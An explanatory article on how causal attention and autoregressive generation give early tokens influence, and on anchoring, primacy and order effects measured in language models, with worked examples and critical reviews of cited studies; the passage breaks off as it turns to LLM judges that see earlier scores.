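# Autoregressive generation and the persistence of initial framings in language-model reasoning

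## How a language model writes from left to right, and what counts as a framing effect

A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It bases each token on all the text so far, including its own earlier output. This is called autoregressive generation.

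Early text therefore stays in the model's input at every later step, whether the user or the model wrote it. An initial framing is an early number, claim, interpretation or tentative answer that shapes how the model uses later material. Users often want this influence, since a model that lost track of the question halfway through its answer would be useless. In other cases it is an error, as when an arbitrary number in a prompt shifts an estimate toward that number. Telling these cases apart requires knowing roughly how the model works and how early text should affect an answer.

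### The chain rule and one step of generation

A language model gives a probability to any string of tokens x₁, …, xₙ through the chain rule of probability:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ₌₁ⁿ P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", and the first factor is P(x₁) because nothing comes before it. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, derives the rule by splitting off the last token. The probability of the whole string equals the probability of the last token given the tokens before it, times the probability of those earlier tokens. Repeating the split until no tokens remain gives the product.

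A language model predicts the next token from the text already present, called the prefix. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) uses the example prefix "The capital of Germany is". The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, with the highest for "Berlin", a much lower one for "Bonn" and a still lower one for "Paris". The software then draws one token from that distribution, or takes the most probable one, and appends it to the prefix. The model computes a new distribution from the longer prefix, and the process repeats until the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit.

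Suppose the model samples "Bonn". The next distribution is conditional on "The capital of Germany is Bonn", and the formula contains nothing that marks "Bonn" as a mistake or as a word the model wrote. The model might go on to describe the Rhine, or it might correct itself if its training has made a correction likely after such a sentence.

The chain rule permits both because it holds for every probability distribution over strings, including one in which the first token has no bearing on the tenth. It can also be written equally well from right to left. The rule therefore allows later tokens to depend on earlier ones, but it doesn't determine how strongly they do. That depends on the particular trained network, and only analysis of that network or experiments on it can settle it.

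### What the network does with the prefix

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls it the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original base model), and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention step, in which positions exchange information, and a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately.

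For the attention step, the network computes three further vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position t with the keys of the positions it may draw on, and the better the match, the more of that position's value it takes over. The output is a weighted sum:

oₜ = Σⱼ≤ₜ αₜⱼ vⱼ, with αₜⱼ proportional to exp(qₜ · kⱼ / √d)

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, d is the dimension of the key vectors, and the weights α add up to 1. Each layer runs several of these operations in parallel (eight in the original Transformer).

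The network then adds this output to the vector that went in. Engineers call this a residual connection and write it as x + Sublayer(x). Each position's vector is a running total of the original token's vector and everything the layers have added to it. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

The sum above runs only over positions j up to t. This restriction, called the causal mask, lets a position draw information only from itself and earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues implement it by setting the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero. They need the mask because the model is trained to predict every token of a known text at once, and without it each position could attend to the token it has to predict. *BOS Summary* (2026) points out that the marker that opens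 a sequence can attend only to itself, so its vector contains nothing about the prompt, even though later tokens often attend to it heavily.

The mask also applies within the prompt. The model processes the whole prompt together before it writes anything, a step that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls prefilling. In the standard design, later lines don't affect how the model encodes earlier ones during this step. If a long document comes first and the question comes at the end, the model encodes the document without the question.

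To produce the next token, the network uses only the newest query, but it uses the keys and values of all the tokens so far. Because the keys and values of earlier tokens do not depend on later ones, as *Lexico* (2024) notes, the software can save time by storing them in a KV cache and reusing them at each step. The early representations stay fixed because the mask hides later text from earlier tokens. Without the cache, the software would recompute the same vectors at each step, aside from rounding differences.

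*Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this limitation with the sentence "the old man the boat". Most readers first take "man" for a noun and have to go back, because here it is a verb and "the old" are the people who man the boat. When a transformer computes its vectors for "man", it can use only "the old man", and those vectors don't change afterwards. At "the boat", the model can use all the earlier positions to build a representation in which "man" is a verb. Everything it writes afterwards can draw on that representation, but the old vectors also remain available.

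In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 open models four multiple-choice reading tests, placing the passage either before or after the question and options. The models averaged 69.26% correct when the passage came first and 54.54% when it came last. When the passage comes last, the model encodes the options before it has seen the passage, so the option vectors contain no information from it. Repeating the options after the passage recovered 8.2 of the 14.72 lost points, because the vectors for the second copy can include information from the passage. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) also describes this use of repetition.

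Two further results from the same experiments are weaker evidence than they seem. Models that read in both directions had a gap of only 0.02 points, but these were BERT and its relatives, older models trained differently, so they differ in more than the mask. Ok and Lee also blocked the options from attending to the passage in the good arrangement, and accuracy fell to 42.46%, well below the score for the bad arrangement, which suggests that the intervention disrupted more than that one pathway. The main result does not depend on either finding, but it covers only models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

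The standard design keeps early vectors fixed, but autoregressive generation does not require this. Song and colleagues built a variant that keeps updating half of its keys as the text grows and still writes from left to right. A late token can receive most of the attention weight at any step if its key matches the query well, so the mask alone does not determine which text has the most influence. However, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove for a simplified network that stacking masked layers shifts influence toward the earliest positions.

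### Anchoring and its neighbours

The vocabulary for these effects comes largely from psychology. In the best-known experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), people estimated quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The experimenters first spun a wheel of fortune. Participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from that number. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. The 20-point gap between the medians was about 0.36 of the 55-point gap between the wheel numbers, a ratio that later researchers call the anchoring index. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

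Tversky and Kahneman called this anchoring and proposed that people start from an initial value and adjust too little. They also showed that the starting value can come from the person's own work. Two groups of high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order (the correct answer is 40,320). Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, and those who began with 8 × 7 had a larger partial result to extrapolate from. A language model that continues from its own first steps clearly resembles these students in its behaviour, but "insufficient adjustment" is a hypothesis about human thought, and a network can produce the same pattern of answers through a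 different mechanism.

The blackboard experiment mixes several effects that experiments on language models have to keep apart. What separates them is the thing the experimenter changes.

| Effect | What the experimenter changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | A value shown before an estimate | The quantity and the evidence about it |
| Framing effect | The wording of the outcomes, as gains or as losses | The outcomes themselves |
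| Primacy | The position of the material; the earliest has more influence | Its content |
| Recency | The position of the material; the latest has more influence | Its content |
| Order dependence | The arrangement of items whose order carries no information | The items |
| Persistence of the first answer | The tentative answer already on the page | The question and the later evidence |

The framing effect studied in psychology is much narrower than an initial framing. Telling patients that 90 of 100 people survive an operation gives them the same information as telling them that 10 of 100 die, yet people choose differently depending on which they hear. The difference comes from the wording, not from a number that shifts their estimates or a change in the order of the information.

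Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, test framing and anchoring separately. In their anchoring test, the model plays a manager who must choose how much of a resource, such as a marketing budget, to allocate, from 0% to 100%. One version of the prompt asks only for this percentage, while the other first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than a given percentage, such as 87%.

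Order dependence means that a model's answer changes when the items are reordered, whereas primacy and recency are tendencies to favour the first or last items. A model can be strongly order dependent without showing either tendency overall, for instance if it favours the first item in half of the questions and the last item in the other half. An average over all questions would then hide the order dependence.

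### When early text should matter

Some of these effects are appropriate in some settings. If a case file opens with a confession, the rest of the file should read differently. An effect is an error when early text changes the answer despite being irrelevant to the question, or when the text's position changes the answer despite carrying no information.

The usual standard for both is Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability given new evidence. In its simplest form, the rule multiplies the odds of a claim by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, suppose two witnesses describe a car accident, the claim is that the driver ran a red light, and the odds before any testimony are even. Anna's statement is three times as likely if the claim is true, and Ben's is twice as likely if it is false. A reasoner who reads Anna's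 statement first starts with odds of 1, moves to 3, and then moves to 1.5 after reading Ben's. One who reads Ben's first moves to 0.5 and then to 1.5. After one statement, the first reasoner puts the probability at 75% and the second at 33%, but both finish at 60% because multiplication gives the same result in any order.

The order in which a reader meets the statements does not affect their joint probability, even if the witnesses are not independent. If Ben had talked to Anna beforehand, his statement would add less to hers, and the reasoner would have to weigh it given hers. But the chain rule gives the same total whichever statement the reasoner starts with.

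An urn problem in Tversky and Kahneman illustrates the same point with exact numbers. An urn holds red and white balls, two thirds of one colour and one third of the other, and the question is whether red is the majority. If both possibilities are equally likely before any draw, each red ball drawn doubles the odds for red and each white ball halves them. Four red and one white give odds of 8 to 1, and twelve red and eight white give 16 to 1, regardless of the order in which they are drawn.

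Irrelevant content should not change a judgment. Tversky and Kahneman told people that a man called Dick came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and added a description written to fit both professions equally well. The probability that he was an engineer should have stayed at 0.7. People said 0.5, whether the group had 70 engineers or only 30.

Applying the standard to language models takes care because it is not always clear that a piece of text is uninformative. People watched the wheel of fortune spin, so they could see that its number was random. In the budget test of Malberg and colleagues, the model sees a question about 87% and has no way to know that a program inserted the figure. A person might reasonably suspect that whoever asked had a reason to mention it. A well-informed seller's asking price is evidence about value, so it should move an estimate. Order can be informative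 too: the steps of a proof have to come in sequence, a later instruction may cancel an earlier one, and a search engine puts the results it rates best at the top.

A model can also pass the test and still be wrong. If it answered "60%" to every question, order would have no effect on its answers. Tversky and Kahneman make a similar point about probability judgments in general, which can be consistent with one another and still conflict with everything else a person knows.

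A model's own first answer is the hardest case to judge by this standard. It adds no outside evidence, since the model produced it from the question and what it had already learned. It can still contain useful work that later steps should build on, such as a correct intermediate sum. Keeping a first answer is an error only to the extent that the model gives it more weight than its reliability warrants. To show that the model has made this error, an experimenter has to know how often such first answers are correct.

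## Why causal attention gives early tokens more influence

At the final position, the causal mask gives the first token an advantage only when layers are stacked. A single layer gives it none, because the final position can attend to every token. But after the first layer, each position holds a mixture of the tokens up to that point, so every mixture can contain the first token while only one can contain the last.

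### Four tokens with equal attention

Suppose a text has four tokens and each position spreads its attention equally over itself and everything before it. Position 1 gives all its weight to token 1, position 2 gives half each to tokens 1 and 2, position 3 gives a third to each of the first three tokens, and position 4 gives a quarter to each of the four. If we ignore the rest of the network, the vector at position 4 after one layer is a plain average of the four tokens.

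In the second layer, position 4 again averages over four positions, but positions 2 to 4 now hold mixtures. Position 1 still holds only token 1, which also makes up half of position 2, a third of position 3 and a quarter of position 4. Token 1's new weight is therefore (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4, or about 0.52. Token 4 appears only in position 4, where it makes up a quarter, so its weight drops to 1/4 × 1/4, or about 0.06. A third layer repeats the averaging.

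| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The example does not depend on what the tokens mean. The weight gain goes mainly to the first token. Token 2's weight rises slightly in the second layer, then falls below its starting value in the third. This matters for anchoring because an early claim in a prompt is hardly ever in the first token.

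Equal attention is a reasonable assumption for an untrained network, because with random weights a query matches one key about as well as another. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) uses it for such networks. Trained networks attend very unequally, so the example needs a more general version.

### Unlimited depth and the pull of positional encodings

The theorem from Wu and colleagues mentioned earlier is that generalisation. It allows any pattern of attention the mask permits, and it says that as the number of layers grows without limit, the first token's share of the cumulative weight at every position approaches 1. For any later token j, the share after t layers is at most

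C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The bound shrinks exponentially with depth, and faster for later tokens.

The proof is easier to follow as a random walk. The walk starts at the last position in the top layer and goes down one layer at a time, moving to a position with probability equal to its attention weight. Because of the mask, the walk can only stay where it is or move left. A token's cumulative weight is the probability that the walk ends on it. Softmax computes attention weights from exponentials, so no permitted weight is exactly zero. Every step therefore has at least some small probability ε of reaching token 1, and the walk cannot leave token 1 after reaching it.

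The theorem covers a network made only of attention, with one attention head per layer and no residual connections or feed-forward parts. It assumes that the query and key matrices and the combined value matrices stay bounded. Without the bound on the query and key matrices, ε could shrink toward zero from layer to layer. The theorem places no conditions on the content of the text.

This generality can make the guarantee weak, because ε may be tiny. If we know only that every permitted weight is at least 0.001, then 32 layers guarantee the first token only about 3% of the total at the last position. The theorem establishes the direction of the drift, but not how far it has gone in a network of ordinary depth.

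The limit itself would also be an odd explanation of anchoring. In many models the first token is a fixed marker that opens every text, so a network that had collapsed onto it would retain no information about the question or the anchor.

Positional encodings give a transformer information about each token's position. Several of them favour nearby tokens, which works against the influence of early ones. Wu and colleagues analyse two. The first, a decay mask, subtracts m from each attention score for every token of distance, so within one layer the weight falls off roughly as e^(−m × distance). Over many layers, however, the number of routes from a token to the final position grows with the distance between them. Multiplying the two effects gives a curve that peaks at a distance of about t / (eᵐ − 1) tokens after t layers.

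With m = 0.8, the value used in the paper's experiments, influence peaks fewer than 2 tokens back after 2 layers and about 26 tokens back after 32. More depth shifts influence toward earlier text, as the paper says, but in a thousand-token prompt, a peak 26 tokens from the end still favors recent text. A weaker decay moves the peak much further back.

The second encoding, RoPE, rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. RoPE also favours nearby tokens when the model relies on the slowly rotating parts of these vectors, but far more weakly, because the slowest parts turn by only about 1/10,000 of a radian per token.

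Wu and colleagues tested the theory by training small attention-only networks to read eight labelled items and then give the label that matched a final query. During training, the right answer was equally likely to be at any position. In the test, they put the same vectors at two positions, swapped which one was correct, and compared accuracy. Deeper networks favoured earlier positions more strongly, whichever encoding they used. The decay mask shifted the preference toward recent items, as did RoPE to a smaller extent.

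They then changed the training data so that the answer always matched the first or the last item. Two-layer networks with positional encodings learned to favour both ends and did worst in the middle. A network with only the causal mask learned to favour the first position but never the last. So the mask makes a bias toward the first position easy to learn, but the training data strongly affected which biases the networks learned.

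### Residual connections and the missing collapse

Chowdhury derives an exact formula for the equal-attention case in a long text. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the text, from just above 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and let H be the number of layers. The density of influence on the final position is

ρ(x) = (1 / (H − 1)!) × (ln 1/x)^(H − 1)

With one layer, the density is 1 everywhere, as in the first row of the table. With two, it is ln(1/x), which is high near the start and falls to 0 at the end. The first tenth of the text therefore has 10% of the influence with one layer, 33% with two and 60% with three. With 24 layers, the first thousandth has almost all of it.

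Real networks also have residual connections. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, likens repeated mixing to stirring paints until only one colour remains, and says that residual connections slow this down because each token keeps getting its own colour back. In the formula, a share α of each layer's output now comes from attention, and the remaining 1 − α passes straight through. For four tokens, three layers and α = 1/2, the final position's weights become about 0.38, 0.22, 0.16 and 0.24. The first token still has the most weight, but the last has more than it did without residual connections, and the third now has the least.

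This is a small version of the U-shape that Chowdhury finds in untrained networks. He gave Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, random weights and measured how much a small change at each of 2,048 positions altered the final vector. The ranking of positions had a 0.99 correlation with his formula, with or without RoPE. RoPE rotates vectors, which changes nothing on average when the vectors are random and have no preferred direction.

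The peak at the end depends heavily on α. The part of the last token that passes straight through all H layers has a weight of (1 − α)^H. With 24 layers, that weight is about 29% if α is 0.05, but less than one part in ten million if α is 1/2. Whether a deep network favors recent tokens therefore depends on how much each layer's attention adds compared with what it leaves in place.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* also compares the untrained network with the same model after training. The U-shape remained, and the ratio of its highest to its lowest point grew from about 100 to about 1,000. Chowdhury concludes that ordinary training doesn't overcome the starting bias. The result is equally consistent with training having strengthened the bias because predicting the next word rewards a model for using recent text. The comparison also covers only one small model, and he notes that sensitivity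 to small changes does not directly measure how well a model retrieves information.

In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) note that nobody has observed a total collapse of influence onto the first token in large trained models. They prove that residual connections can prevent this collapse, but only under the strict condition that the layers' attention shares add up to a finite total over unlimited depth. If every layer has the same share, however small, the network still collapses eventually. Real models have a finite number of layers, so the condition is of little help in predicting their behavior.

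The study covered ten open models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and estimated each layer's attention share from the sizes of its vectors. It used these shares to predict how much each position in a 256-token text would influence the next token, then compared the prediction with the measured effect of small changes to each token. The error was the average distance, as a fraction of the text, that influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the error averaged 0.09 with the estimated shares, compared with 0.62 for attention alone and 0.60 with a fixed share of one half.

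The attention-only prediction puts practically all the influence on the first token, so the distance of 0.62 means the average position of the measured influence is about 62% of the way through the text. The first tokens stand out in the measured profiles, which are often U-shaped, but across these models the later half of the text has more influence in total.

Herasimchyk and colleagues also strengthened or weakened the attention step in six models, and influence shifted toward the start or the end as predicted in all 24 comparisons. This is better evidence than a good fit because they changed the suspected cause. The experiments still concern small changes to ordinary text, and they leave the link to task performance for later work.

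### What the training task contributes

If processing order produces primacy, other networks that read from left to right should show it too. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, tested this with free recall, a task from memory research in which the network reads a list of 64 random nouns and then has to reproduce all of them in any order. They trained every network from scratch on 100,000 such lists and shuffled the target answers so that training favored no particular output order.

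GPT-2 and a small Llama model, both ordinary causal transformers, learned to recall nearly every item and tended to start with the first. A recurrent network, an older design that reads one item at a time and carries a running summary forward, also tended to start with the first item, and its recall was almost perfect near the beginning of the list. But T5, a transformer with separate parts for reading and writing, recalled items from all parts of the list about equally well and was about as likely to start in one place as another.

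The result fits the idea that one-way reading produces primacy, but it is weak evidence about autoregressive generation, because T5 also writes its answer one token at a time from left to right. T5 differs in that its encoder has no causal mask, so every item can draw on every other item before generation begins. The theorem from Wu and colleagues cannot explain the recurrent network's primacy, because that network doesn't stack layers of masked attention. Either one-way reading produces primacy through some more general mechanism, or recurrent networks and causal transformers show it for different reasons. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it compares a single recurrent network with a single T5, and the two differ in many other ways.

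In the same study, recall patterns depended heavily on the task, even though the causal mask was the same in all of these runs. When Salvatore and colleagues asked only for the last one to seven items, the causal transformers showed recency instead. Training on both tasks together gave the GPT-2 models a U-shaped recall curve, while the Llama model's recall stayed nearly perfect and only the end of the list from which it began its answers varied.

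### Attention sinks

Trained transformers often direct a very large share of their attention to the first token or first few tokens, even when those carry almost no meaning. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. They are not direct evidence that models give too much weight to whatever comes first.

Attention sinks have two main explanations. The common one is that they are a learned way for a head to do nothing. The weights in an attention step must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve must still put its weight somewhere, and the first token is always available. Wu and colleagues instead connect sinks to the causal mask, under which the first token is the only one that every other position can reach, directly or through other positions. They cite earlier experiments in which each position could attend only to a window of recent tokens. The sink stayed on the first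 token of the whole text rather than moving to the first token of each window, as their account predicts. Replacing softmax with a function that can return exact zeros weakened the sinks, which seems to fit both explanations.

A token can gain influence over many layers without attracting unusual attention in any of them. In Chowdhury's model with equal attention, position 4 gives token 1 a weight of 0.25 in every layer, the same as it gives tokens 2, 3 and 4. Token 1's cumulative weight still reaches 0.72, even though there is no sink. Chowdhury's claim that the geometry of the mask is the true origin of sinks is therefore too strong.

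A token with a large attention weight contributes little to a head's output if its value vector is very short. For example, a token with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.01 adds a vector of length 0.008. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 1 adds a vector of length 0.1, which is more than ten times as long.

An opening marker has the same vector for every prompt, so attention to it can't carry a claim made by the user. The first claim comes later, often dozens of tokens into the prompt, and an attention sink may draw attention away from it. Early text that strongly influences a response can also push it in different directions. A model might use an early number as a starting point for its estimate, or mention it in order to reject it.

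Researchers still disagree about whether sinks are useful. Some think that the heads responsible are mostly dormant, others that sinks help keep the computation stable. Salvatore and colleagues tested this in their memory tasks by disrupting the layers where the first token received more than 0.8 of the attention. The GPT-2 models got worse at free recall across the list, especially for the first item, and lost their U-shaped curve on the combined task. Recall of the last few items hardly changed. The sinks therefore seem to matter for retrieving items from a whole list. But the intervention disrupted entire layers, not only their attention to the first token, so some of the damage may come from whatever else those layers do.

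### The claim that anchoring and primacy are unavoidable

The strongest claim about the causal mask comes from Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*. They argue that primacy and anchoring are mathematically inevitable in autoregressive language models, and they support this with theorems, a test of 12 models and two experiments on people. (A third theorem concerns the cost of averaging over all possible orders.)

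Their argument starts with positional privilege, which they define as the total attention a token receives from itself and all later positions, summed over the layers. If each of four tokens divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it, the totals for one layer are about 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. Lemma 1 states that the totals fall from each token to the next, whatever the attention pattern.

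That is false. The proof compares an earlier token j with a later token k and keeps only the attention that j receives before k appears. It drops the difference between what j and k receive from position k onward, as if all those positions attended equally to both. Consider three tokens with the following attention weights:

- position 1: (1, 0, 0)
- position 2: (0.1, 0.9, 0)
- position 3: (0.1, 0.8, 0.1)

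Token 1 receives a total attention weight of 1.2, and token 2 receives 1.7. These weights satisfy the lemma's assumptions, which are only that no weight is negative, at least one position attends to an earlier one, and no position attends to a later one.

Theorem 1 uses only the weaker fact that the first token receives more attention than the last. This does hold in any softmax network with at least two tokens, because the first position must give all its attention to itself, while the last token receives attention only from its own position, which also attends to every earlier token.

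The bigger problem is that Theorem 1 counts any sensitivity to order as primacy bias. It states that for any such model, some input has two orderings that give different output probabilities. This would include a model that always gives the most weight to the last witness statement it reads, and any model that can distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". The paper's definition of primacy requires the two inputs to mean the same thing, but the theorem omits that condition. The proof also assumes that the output depends on position, which is very close to the conclusion.

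Under Theorem 2, which concerns anchoring, the model's estimate must carry a minimum amount of information about any anchor that comes before the question. This minimum is the product of the number of layers, the average attention to the anchor and the entropy of the anchor's value vector, a measure of how much that vector varies. Assuming 32 layers, an average attention of 0.05 and 2 nats of entropy for a typical model, the minimum is 3.2 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits).

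In a standard anchoring experiment, however, the anchor takes one of two values, such as 10 or 65, so it carries at most ln 2 nats of information, or about 0.69. No estimate can contain more information about the anchor than the anchor itself does. The paper describes its figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate, but the figure cannot be a lower bound of any kind, in part because the formula counts the same information again in every layer and ignores the possibility that later steps discard it. For example, a network that attends to the anchor and then answers "60%" to every question meets the theorem's assumptions, but its answer carries no information about the anchor.

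Even a correct version of the theorem would not establish anchoring. The paper's definition of anchoring requires the estimate to rise when the anchor rises, but the theorem does not establish which way the estimate moves. An estimate that moved away from the anchor would also carry information about it.

The experiment with 12 models is separate from the proofs, so its results could hold even though the theorems fail. Wu, Guo and Yiu adapted 20 estimation questions from earlier research on people, each with a low or a high anchor, such as 15°F or 85°F for the highest temperature recorded in Antarctica. They placed the anchor in one of eight sentences before the question. The models came from 2024 or earlier and included GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. The six anchoring rates they list range from 38.4% for Mistral-Large to 51.2% for Llama-3-70B. Averaged over the models, anchors in earlier sentences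 had a stronger effect, and an exponential decay curve explained 89% of the variation, compared with 74% for a straight line.

The data behind this are thin. Each model had 200 trials, fewer than the 320 possible combinations of question, anchor and position. If the anchoring rate is a share of trials, GPT-4's 42.3% should have an uncertainty of about ±7 percentage points, but the paper gives about ±3.

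The experiments on people have a similar problem. In the first, participants' estimates covered on average 51% of the distance from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came before some background text, and 68% when it came after, so the earlier anchor had more influence. The reported effect size is 0.52 standard deviations, within the predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55, but the published means and standard deviations give about 0.79.

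If the position effect in the 12 models is real, it is evidence that earlier anchors are stronger in models of that generation. It cannot show that the causal mask is responsible, because all 12 models have the mask and all learned from text written by people, who often put important information first. Separating these two possible causes would require a comparison like the one between GPT-2 and T5, with anchors instead of word lists.

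## What anchoring experiments on language models find

In anchoring experiments, researchers ask a model the same question with different anchors in the prompt and compare the answers. This can measure how much an anchor changed the answer, but not identify what in the model caused the change. Depending on the task, a number in the prompt can have no influence on the answer or almost completely determine it.

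### The standard design and the anchoring index

The standard design uses three versions of a prompt. The control contains only the question, the second adds a low anchor, and the third adds a high anchor. Researchers usually run each version many times, because a model that samples its tokens can give a different answer on each run.

The anchoring index, which comes from a 1995 study of people by Jacowitz and Kahneman, divides the gap between the median estimates by the gap between the anchors:

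index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose a model's median estimate of the number of rooms in a hotel is 380 with an anchor of 200 and 560 with an anchor of 800. The estimates differ by 180 and the anchors by 600, so the index is 180/600, or 0.30. An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the estimates differed by as much as the anchors. The index is negative if the higher anchor produces the lower estimate.

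The control version shows how much each anchor contributed. If the median without an anchor is 450, the low anchor lowered the estimate by 70 out of a possible 250 (0.28), and the high anchor raised it by 110 out of a possible 350 (0.31). If the control median were 560 instead, the low anchor would account for the entire effect.

When quantities such as populations or prices range over several orders of magnitude, researchers often compare ratios instead of differences. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) computes the index for each question from natural logarithms. In the hotel example, that gives ln(560/380) / ln(800/200) = 0.388 / 1.386, or about 0.28.

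Other measures of anchoring look similar but work differently, and on some of them a lower figure means stronger anchoring. For example, the percentages that Wu, Guo and Yiu reported for people measure movement away from the anchor.

### From broad benchmarks to more careful controls

Malberg and colleagues ran a large early test in 2024. They used GPT-4o to write 200 management scenarios, and from each they generated five tests for anchoring and five for each of 29 other biases. They gave all 30,000 tests to 20 models from eight developers. The anchoring tests were the allocation questions described earlier, each with a single anchor.

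Their bias score measures how far each of two answers is from a reference value, then divides the difference between those distances by the larger one. Leaving aside a scaling constant, the score runs from −1 to 1. Because of the division, it is a poor measure of how far an answer moved. If the reference value is an anchor of 87%, a model that moves from 50% to 70% scores 20/37, or 0.54. A model that moves from 80% to 90% scores 4/7, or 0.57, although it moved only half as far.

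Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases and found evidence of each bias in at least some of the models. Developers have since replaced most models of that generation.

Smaller experiments soon found large differences between models. In a pricing scenario, *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports an index of about 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5. The other models gave the same answer on every run, regardless of the anchor. Twenty identical answers to one question provide little more evidence than one answer, so this result only weakly suggests that those models resist anchors in general.

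An anchor can also change the probabilities of the possible answers without changing which one is most likely. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) measured these probabilities directly in six open models. Most of the shifts were toward the anchor, but their size varied substantially from model to model.

These numbers don't measure whether a model was wrong to use the anchor, because testing that requires varying the reason for believing it. AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and tests several ways they can enter a prompt. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, which describes AnchorBench as the work closest to its own design, presents the same number either as the output of a random generator or as a figure from a reliable source. A shift toward the number is an error when it is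 presented as random, but may be justified when it is attributed to a reliable source.

### Known facts and invented quantities

Models are also unusual experimental subjects because their training text describes the classic experiments and their results. A model might have learned the answer to a textbook question, or it might recognise the experiment and reproduce what people did. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate these possibilities using gpt-oss-120B, a model with 120 billion parameters whose weights OpenAI has published.

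Half of the questions were about general knowledge and half were about invented quantities, such as facts about commodities that do not exist. Half of the prompts presented the questions as part of a study of anchoring, and the rest presented the same questions as routine estimation tasks. Some prompts also described the model as agreeable or sceptical. Each combination yielded 150 to 160 usable answers.

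On general knowledge, the median anchoring index was 0.000 in every combination. On invented quantities, it ranged from 0.90 to 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor. Bose gives a figure of about 0.49 for people.

Naming the experiment made no difference on general knowledge. On invented quantities, with no personality description, it raised the index only slightly, from 0.95 to 1.01. Imitation of the textbook result is therefore an unlikely explanation. A model imitating it should have shown the effect on the textbook questions, but the effect was absent there.

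A median shift of zero is compatible with large shifts on a minority of questions. On 3% to 4% of the invented items, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher. The anchoring experiment covered only one model at one sampling temperature, but Bose notes that Pagliaro's earlier study of eight models also found weak anchoring on factual quantities.

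### Whether following the only number available is an error

In earlier drafts, Bose described the copying of anchors as mechanical. The published version gives equal weight to the possibility that the model sensibly used the only information in the prompt. A simple calculation shows why the results are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

Suppose a reasoner has a guess with standard deviation s, and treats the anchor as an independent measurement of the same quantity with standard deviation r. If both errors follow a normal distribution, Bayes' rule gives a weighted average of the guess and the anchor. The weight on the anchor is

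w = s² / (s² + r²)

Raising the anchor by 100 raises the estimate by 100w, so w is also the anchoring index. The index is near 0 for a reasoner who knows the answer, because s is near 0, and approaches 1 for a reasoner who knows nothing, because s is very large. The results for gpt-oss-120B match the formula at both ends. In the hotel example, an index of 0.30 would be correct for a reasoner whose own guess had a standard deviation of 100 rooms and who assumed the anchor had a standard deviation of about 153.

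The appropriate anchoring index then depends entirely on r, which describes how reliable the anchor is. A number from a wheel of fortune carries no information about the quantity, so r is effectively infinite and the index should be 0, however little the reasoner knows. But if the quantity is invented, repeating the number as an estimate doesn't reduce accuracy, because there is no true value. One could argue that the model should say it doesn't know the answer, but the anchoring index doesn't measure whether models admit this.

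The informative cases lie between these extremes, where a model has only partial knowledge. Bose did not test such questions, on which people often show partial anchoring. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) relates anchoring to the model's confidence. Most practical uses of language models fall in this middle range, but there the anchor is often an earlier judgment by another system, which the model has some reason to take seriously.

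### Judges that see earlier scores

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of another. If a text fails and is revised, the prompt for grading it again may still contain the earlier score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the earlier score affects the new one.

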